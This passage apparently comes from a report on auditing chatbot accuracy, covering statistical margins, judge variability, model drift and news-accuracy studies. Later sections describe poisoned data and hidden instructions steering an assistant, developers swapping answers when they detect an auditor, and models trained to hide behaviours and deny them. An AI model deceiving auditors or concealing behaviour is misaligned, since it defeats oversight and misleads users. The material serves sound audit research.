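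Testing several systems creates another problem, because each additional comparison raises the chance of finding a false difference. Four assistants make six pairs. If all four were equally accurate and the comparisons were independent, a 5% threshold would give about a 26% chance of at least one false "significant" difference. A simple remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 questions and found that claims about which model was better were justified only after accounting for both pairing and multiple comparisons.

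### Keeping the scoring the same

Both rounds need the same scoring rule and the same LLM judge, but even the same judge can give different verdicts on the same item. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran four Gemini and Claude judges with fixed versions and the randomness set to zero. It reports that verdicts on individual items varied by only 0.13% for Claude Haiku, but by 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by about 40% on close calls. These changes didn't reverse the overall ranking, and the limited number of prompts added more uncertainty than they did.

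The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions can matter more, and adding questions doesn't remove the error they introduce. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) looked at two uses of LLM judges, one concerning safety and the other ideology. Standard errors that ignored these choices were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the margins of error should have been roughly two to three times as wide.

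It makes sense to save the first round's answers and score them again with the second round's, in random order, without telling the judge or the human raters which round each answer came from. The same judge then applies the same standard to both. But a judge with a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90 would still measure a true rise of six percentage points as about five.

#### A decline that depended on formatting

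In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In one test, they sent the models' answers to 50 programming problems directly to a website that runs and checks code. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52% to 10%.

The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, and the website couldn't run code that contained them. When the researchers removed everything except the code, GPT-4's pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems, the margin of error on that 18-point rise is about 19 points if we treat the rounds as separate samples, so the data don't firmly establish an improvement. They also don't suggest that GPT-4 had become worse at programming. The formatting caused real problems for anyone whose software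 ran the answers automatically, though it hardly mattered to someone copying code from a chat.

Scoring rules can also make a system appear to improve. When GPT-4 answered questions through a program that searched Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for a later version. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the program couldn't read it because GPT-4 hadn't used the required format.

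In the study's best-known result, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Half of the 1,000 numbers tested were prime, and the June version called nearly all 1,000 composite (not prime). It would have scored about 2% on a test of only primes and almost 100% on a test of only composite numbers. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt. The 84% came from asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, which the June version mostly stopped doing. Without that request, accuracy fell only from 60% to 51%.

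A small change in average accuracy can also hide many changes in individual answers. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version therefore corrected at most about 4% of the answers and introduced new mistakes in at most about 8%. A user who relied on one of the newly wrong answers could not learn of the mistake from the average.

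To check whether such changes were just random, Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 an opinion survey twice. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

The comparison was possible because developers could choose these dated versions through the API. Chatbot users usually can't choose to keep the old version and may not know that it is gone. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same, as Kirgis and colleagues found when an API model behaved very differently after two months.

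### The BBC's two rounds

The BBC ran its own test before the EBU project. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists judged four assistants' answers to 100 news questions in December 2024. The EBU later compared 362 responses from that test with 237 from the BBC's part of the 2025 study.

| Responses with a significant problem | First round | Second round | Change | Margin, if responses were independent |
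|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% | −14 points | 8 points |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% | −6 points | 7 points |
| Context | 22% | 13% | −9 points | 6 points |
| Separating opinion from fact | 12% | 3% | −9 points | 4 points |

The overall fall is too large to be just chance. Allowing for a correlation of 0.10 between responses to the same question would widen its margin of error only to about nine points. The fall in accuracy problems is less certain. Much of it came from Gemini, whose rate fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve.

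The comparison can't show how much the assistants themselves improved, because the tests changed too. The questions were about different news, and the EBU acknowledges small differences in method and definitions. The BBC also used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. The real improvement was larger than the table suggests if paid versions are better, and smaller if the second set of questions was easier. Repeating some of the first round's questions on the same kinds of account would have helped to separate these explanations, though the correct answers to some of them would have changed.

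Refusals also fell, from 13 to one. This affects comparisons between rounds because a system that stops refusing can give both more right answers and more wrong ones. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots spread false claims 35% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero, according to figures the EBU quotes. If all the other responses were satisfactory, the headline about false claims doubling is accurate but omits that satisfactory responses also rose, from 51% to 65%.

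### Full Fact's daily questions

Two rounds of testing several months apart can't show when a change happened or whether it lasted. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, as described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from its 2026 benchmark. It scores the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on democratically important questions.

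For the first report, staff annotated by hand repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods circulating about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented old policies or figures as current, and several gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent over time, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

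Repeating the same questions daily is a good way to study consistency but gives a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Twenty-two questions asked on 70 days would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot. If the within-question correlation were 0.5, these would provide only as much information as about 43 independent answers. The estimated error rate for British civic questions in general would still depend heavily on which 22 Full Fact chose.

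A chatbot can answer a question wrong on Sunday and right on Monday by chance, without the company having fixed anything. Suppose it has a constant 30% chance of getting the question wrong each day. The chance that it will be wrong one day and right the next is 21%, so this would happen about 14 times in ten weeks without any change to the system. A real correction would look more like 35 days of mostly wrong answers followed by 35 days of right ones. Asking each question several times on the same day would also help to tell random variation from a change in the system.

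Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims and fake images before and after publishing articles that debunked them. Several models gave misinformation both times. Companies objected that Full Fact had used the API and outdated models. This objection is fair if readers take the results to describe the companies' current apps.

Before-and-after tests like this could measure how quickly chatbots take up a correction, but they need a comparison group. Suppose the error rate falls from 40% to 25% on claims fact-checkers have written about, and from 40% to 35% on similar claims they haven't. The articles could then account for only about 10 of the 15 percentage points, because the chatbots improved by 5 points without them.

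Full Fact plans more reports over the next year. It describes the benchmark in *A benchmark for AI to build trust* as public and auditable, so outsiders can check the reference answers. But like any published test, it will need some new questions in later rounds.

### How long a result stays valid

How long an accuracy figure stays valid depends on how much the system changes. A hospital that runs a particular open-weight model on its own computers, with fixed instructions and documents, can rely on a result for longer than someone using a consumer chatbot that the provider may change at any time. Behaviour has changed substantially within two months under one model name, so it seems reasonable to treat a chatbot's error rate as out of date after two or three months unless a newer check supports it.

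Some events should lead to a retest immediately:

- the provider announces a new model, or the name on the screen changes;
- an identity test no longer matches the stored fingerprint;
- the deployer changes the hidden instructions, search, filters or documents;
- a law, price or medical guideline in the reference answers changes;
- the product reaches a new country, language or group of users.

A system can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. If the reference answers to 20 of 500 test questions change and the system keeps giving the old ones, its accuracy falls by up to four percentage points. The auditor should update the reference answers but report those 20 questions separately, so that readers can tell whether the system's answers are out of date or it has become worse in general.

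An auditor can run a smaller set of questions each week between full tests. Suppose the set has 200 questions and 10% of the marks change between runs by chance alone. A paired comparison then has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in accuracy of about six points. Detecting a two-point drop with the same reliability would take nearly 2,000 questions.

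Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With a 5% threshold, weekly tests of an unchanged system would raise two or three a year. A 1% threshold would reduce this to about one every two years but would miss more real changes. In either case, the auditor should repeat the test before announcing a decline.

Finding no significant change doesn't by itself confirm the old result, because a small test may miss a large change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, which set in advance how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. For example, an auditor might decide that an error rate is still usable if accuracy has moved by less than three points. A measured drop of 1.0 point with a margin of error of 1.5 meets that standard. With a margin of 4, the same drop doesn't, and the auditor would need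 to ask the system more questions before relying on the old figure.

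## Explaining the errors, and what outputs alone cannot show

An error rate doesn't explain why a system gets things wrong. Two chatbots can fail on 10% of questions, one because it finds outdated pages and the other because it misreads good ones. An outside auditor can learn something about causes by changing only one part of the test and counting the errors again.

### Changing one thing at a time

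Suppose a chatbot gets 30 of 200 questions about voting rules wrong, and the auditor suspects that it isn't finding the right official pages. The auditor can ask the 30 questions again in two ways, once with the text of the right page pasted in and once unchanged. The unchanged repeat is needed because chatbots' answers vary, so some of the 30 would be right on a second attempt anyway. If 25 answers are right with the page and six are right without it, missing pages account for about 19 of the 30 errors.

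Other changes help to answer other questions:

| Change | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|
| Switch web search off | How much the answers depend on search |
| Paste in the correct page | Whether the system can read the right information once it has it |
| Translate the question | Whether it does worse in another language |
| Replace a false detail with the true one | Whether it goes along with users' mistakes |
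| Name the relevant rule | Whether it can explain a rule that it otherwise leaves out |

Comparing two companies' chatbots shows which is more accurate but not why, because their models, search tools and hidden instructions all differ at once. Outside testers can change only what the product allows. For example, adding published hidden instructions to API requests didn't reproduce the scores that Wang and colleagues measured on the websites.

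### Same-day news in six languages

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these comparisons. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, the researchers collected the top stories from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each service's stories, about details such as a date, a place or the size of a budget. They put each day's questions to six chatbots that same day, with web search on. In total, they asked 2,100 questions and got 12,600 answers.

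The false-premise columns in this table come from a smaller test of four chatbots.

| Chatbot | All questions | US & Canada | Hindi | Correct with a false premise | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
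| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | – | – |

Four of the six systems scored above 90% on questions about events that the BBC had reported within about a day. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 is too small to be strong evidence that it is more accurate, especially since Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and may score higher on its own phrasing.

The researchers describe their subjects as the production systems the public uses, but they queried them through APIs from servers in the United States, so scores on the websites could be different.

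#### Without answer options

People rarely give a chatbot five answers to choose from. On 6 April 2026, the researchers asked a new day's questions both with and without the options, collecting 850 pairs of answers. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70% to 71% without them, depending on which of three LLM judges marked the answers. Removing the options more than doubled the error rate but did not change the ranking of the chatbots.

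Because the questions, chatbots and date were the same, the format is the obvious explanation for the drop. Lucky guesses explain only part of it, since a system that knew 71% of the answers and guessed at random among five options for the rest would score about 77%, not 87%. The chatbots may also have ruled out implausible options or searched the web for the listed options. The drop was measured on one day's news, so its size is less certain than its existence.

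#### Without web search

Switching search off lowered the tested chatbots' accuracy on the US & Canada questions from 89–97% to 51–61%. The drop was smallest for GPT-5, at 31 points, and largest for Grok 4, at 46 points. Only search changed, so this is strong evidence that the chatbots needed it for many of these questions.

The result doesn't explain the errors that chatbots made with search on. Some could come from bad searches and others from misreading a good page.

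#### The lower scores in Hindi

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services. Even if the chatbots had always failed on the same questions, chance would rarely produce a gap this large.

The chatbots' lower accuracy in Hindi may not be due to the language, because the Hindi questions came from different articles. BBC Hindi published more local, transport and education stories, on which the chatbots were less accurate in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic reduced the gap but didn't remove it. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's voting test is better evidence about the effect of language because it used the same questions in English and Spanish.

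Suzgun and colleagues think the chatbots understood Hindi well but searched badly in it, often relying on English pages that gave different details. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English sources said 10% to 12%. English Wikipedia was the most-cited website for Hindi questions, but it received only 3.1% of the citations, so its rank doesn't show that English sources dominated overall.

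The tests without search are better evidence for the paper's explanation. The paper reports that GPT-5 scored about 60% on the Hindi questions without search and about 58% on the US & Canada ones, which were in English. Search added only 15 points in Hindi, compared with 31 in English. If poor Hindi were the main problem, GPT-5 should have done worse in Hindi without search too. However, the options may have been easier to guess in one set than the other.

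Even if search is the weak point, the cause could be the search index, the ranking of results, the model's search terms or a shortage of Hindi coverage. Searching from American servers may also have favoured English pages. An auditor could test two of these explanations by sending the same questions from India and by translating them into English. Telling the others apart would require access to the companies' search systems.

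#### Classifying errors after the fact

To explain the errors, the researchers had three LLM judges sort all 1,497 of them into eight categories:

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no useful source | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Had the right information but gave the answer in the wrong form | 9.2% |
| Replaced the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
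| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualification such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The paper attributes the 71.5% of errors in the first two rows to retrieval, meaning the search for sources. This is based on three LLM judges' classifications of each answer, not on an experiment. All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors. For another 9.4%, each chose a different category, and a fixed order of priority decided between them. If that order had wrongly put all of those errors under retrieval, the correct share would still be 62%. But LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes as each other, and no human checked their classifications.

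Some of the answers marked wrong reflect disagreements between sources. One question asked for the average audience of the television drama *Dawson's Creek*. The BBC said about six million, but Grok found figures for each season, calculated an average of 4.95 million and chose "five million". The study marked this wrong, although Grok's answer may be more accurate. In another case, GPT-5 submitted option A and then explained that D was the correct answer, an error unrelated to search.

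Retrieval probably caused many of the errors, and the result fits the tests without search. Giving the chatbots the BBC article with each question they got wrong would test this directly. It would show how many errors disappear when a chatbot has the right source, without asking a judge to guess what went wrong.

#### Questions with a false premise

Over four days, the researchers also changed a detail in some US & Canada questions to make it false. One question asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation", but the BBC's figure of 53% came from the Center for Progressive Reform. Accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions to between 19% and 70% on the altered ones.

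Besides the false detail, the altered questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and a caption in the paper says that choosing it was the correct response. A chatbot that pointed out the mistake about the Heritage Foundation and then chose 53% would have failed, even though its explanation might have helped a user.

Claude identified the false premise in 78 of 100 questions but answered only 46 correctly, so at least 32 times it identified the problem and still chose a wrong option. Grok answered 70 correctly but identified only 59 false premises. Suzgun and colleagues attribute Grok's result to its search, but a general tendency to choose "insufficient information" would have the same effect. Asking the original questions with the sixth option added would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

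The experiment shows that small false details in a question can mislead chatbots that answer ordinary questions well. It can't show how often this happens in daily use, because nobody measured how often users include such details. Models did much better on the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's leading questions about voting, but many of the false claims in those questions were already well known.

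### Finding which part of the system failed

In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. Someone may have tampered with the model's training data, planted a false document in the database it searches or hidden instructions in text it reads. Any of these could produce the same advice, and so could an update to the model.

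The firm can check its own documents and logs but, unlike the model's provider, can't inspect the model's training. A regulator who sees only the assistant's answers has to infer the cause of an error from them, with much less confidence.

Real faults can be just as hard to separate. In March and April 2026, Anthropic released three unrelated changes that made its programming tool, Claude Code, work worse. The changes affected different users at different times, so people reported very different problems over six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The model and the API were unaffected.

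An outsider could have run the same tasks through Claude Code and the API and found that only Claude Code had got worse, suggesting that the problem was in the product, not the model. Identifying the three changes would have been much harder. One bug appeared only when users returned to old sessions, and Anthropic says its own engineers took more than a week to discover and confirm the cause.

Some faults are hard even to notice from outside. In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first reports looked like normal variation in feedback, but the company later found three infrastructure bugs.

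Outputs also don't reveal many of the differences between companies. In the news study, Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while GPT-5 almost never did and Claude never did. The BBC restricts AI companies' access to its website, so the difference may reflect how far each company respects those restrictions rather than how good its search is. The hidden instructions each company gives its model may also matter, but only Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, publish theirs.

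### Mistakes, lies and intentions

A false answer looks the same whether the system has made a mistake or is deceiving the user. An auditor can look for a pattern by asking the question in different circumstances. Suppose a shop's assistant repeatedly says the shop's own jacket is waterproof when it isn't, but describes competitors' jackets correctly. That would be suspicious, but the assistant might be copying a mistake from the shop's product page.

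Testers can't reliably find the cause of an error by asking the chatbot why it gave that answer. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations often don't match how they reached their answers.

Outputs reveal even less about the people who built the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that much of American law considers intent when assigning blame. A test could show that a chatbot repeatedly gives the wrong refund deadline, but finding out whether managers knew would require documents or witnesses. The auditor can still count the error without knowing anyone's motive, because the user receives wrong information either way.

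### Rare inputs

A system may fail only when a question contains an unusual word, date or combination of details. If such a trigger appears in one question in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. Any upper limit the auditor calculates for the rate of rare errors applies only to the population sampled, so a trigger could still be common in questions from another group of users.

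Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that choosing questions adaptively, based on earlier answers, can't remove this problem in the worst case. For m questions and a trigger with probability ε, the expected error in estimating the risk can be at least:

(ε × L / 4) × (1 − m × ε)

L is how much worse the answers are when the trigger is present. If every triggered answer is wrong and all the others are right, L is 1. With 1,000 questions and a trigger that appears in one of every 10,000, the minimum error is about 0.002 percentage points.

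That uncertainty hardly affects an overall error rate. But the trigger adds only 0.01 percentage points to the rate, so the uncertainty is almost a quarter of the risk the auditor is trying to measure. This matters a great deal if the triggered answer could kill someone.

### What people do with the answers

An accuracy test doesn't show whether anyone believed a wrong answer or acted on it. A voter who is given a false deadline might check it against an official website, or might believe it and stay at home. Two chatbots with the same error rate can also do different amounts of harm if one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes plausible ones.

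Suzgun and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of Americans who use chatbots for news said they had seen information they thought was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. But people can report only the errors they notice, so a chatbot whose errors are convincing might do well in such a survey.

To measure the effect on beliefs, a researcher could randomly assign volunteers to see correct or incorrect answers and let them check other sources as they normally would. The researcher would later ask what they believed or planned to do, and then correct any false information. The difference between the groups would show how often a wrong answer changed someone's mind. The researcher would need access to volunteers, but not to the inside of the AI system.

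### Varying access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how much more an auditor could learn by looking inside the model. They varied the auditor's access to the model, amount of data and computing power. Small neural networks, called probes, stood in for the auditor, and each learned to perform an audit task from the information the researchers gave it. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts and computing power by the size of the probe.

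The three tasks were:

- Estimating a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups.
- Detecting manipulated responses, where a developer secretly returns the model's response to a different input.
- Detecting lies in the replies of four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Each of the first two tasks used about 1,500 small classifiers, which the researchers had trained on artificial data with only five input features. These classifiers are far simpler than a chatbot. None of the tasks measured factual accuracy.

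The table shows how much results improve with more of each resource. For the fairness task, it gives the error, which is the average difference between the estimated fairness gap and the true one. For the other tasks, it gives the AUC (also used in the sepsis studies) for telling manipulated or lying responses from honest ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | More data | Larger probe | More access |
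|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Manipulated responses | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | AUC rises by about 0.19 in total |
| Lies | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | AUC rises by at most 0.035 | First internal layer adds 0.13, and each further layer 0.01 or less |

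Internal access added little to the fairness estimates because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and auditors can make those averages more precise by running more queries. An error rate is also an average over outputs, so internal access should add little to accuracy estimates too, though the experiments didn't test this.

The probe could not detect manipulation from the classifier's yes-or-no predictions alone. Its AUC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had, because a plausible "yes" doesn't show which input produced it. With the model's raw score and internal activity, the probe could check for signs that the response didn't belong to the input. An accuracy auditor is in a better position, because a chatbot's answer contains more information than a yes or no and the auditor has a reference answer. But a company that recognises the auditor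 could still substitute a better answer, and the auditor couldn't detect the substitution from a correct answer alone.

The text of the replies alone was useful for detecting lies. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without internal access reached an AUC of 0.90. A probe with access to one internal layer reached 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 when trained on all 3,000.

The probes did much worse on new kinds of lie. With full access and all the data, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The researchers who built the dataset had produced the training lies by instructing models to deceive, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise the effects of that instruction. In another kind of lie, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave. The probes for two of the language models did no better than chance at detecting this, and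 access to internal layers made detection worse. An auditor with internal access therefore wouldn't yet have a dependable lie detector for a live chatbot.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Auditors can't test every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter and can miss unusual failures. A developer who knows the test can correct the outputs without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors can find a problem by querying the system, but usually can't tell from the outputs why it exists or how to fix it.

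Access to the model's internals could provide evidence that queries can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to suit a user's politics. An auditor with only black-box access can try many conversations and find no sign of this. If the model's internal activity contained no information about the user's politics, that would be stronger evidence that it doesn't adjust its answers to suit them.

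More recent results are less favourable to internal access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or secretly favouring a country, and to deny them. An AI investigator then tried to discover each behaviour, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

With ordinary chat and control of the model's instructions, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, and needed no access to the suspect model's internals. Tools that examined internal activity helped on some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools.

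These results don't show that access to the public version of a chatbot is enough for such investigations. Website users generally can't replace the hidden instructions or make the model continue raw text outside the chat format. In addition, the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of internal information.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the main reply to Casper and colleagues, argues that training data, training methods and a model's general design can't reveal exactly how the finished system behaves, because the same ingredients can produce many different models. Testing the finished system is like crash-testing a car, and an auditor can repeat the test after the manufacturer changes the parts. The paper accepts, though, that some audits need more than black-box access.

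The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues say that a limited number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. That is a serious problem for someone who wants to prove that a system will never help build a weapon. But random sampling supplies the assumption needed to estimate an error rate. If an auditor draws questions at random from a defined population, the answers can give a reliable estimate of the error rate across that population, however the model works inside.

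Black-box access is therefore enough to measure an error rate if the questions represent what people ask, the reference answers are right and the auditor tests the same system the public uses. The first and last conditions are hard to check from outside. A provider's logs would help with both, and would be more useful for this than the model's weights.

Companies' own views on access deserve some caution. According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave auditing inputs and outputs as an example. That is reasonable for error rates, but Google was lobbying on a law that could have required it to reveal more.

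Brundage and colleagues, who focus on safety and security, call assessments based on public products and information "valuable but insufficient". They propose four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. They say the two highest levels aren't yet feasible. Even an auditor with the deepest access available today would have to take some of the company's claims on trust.
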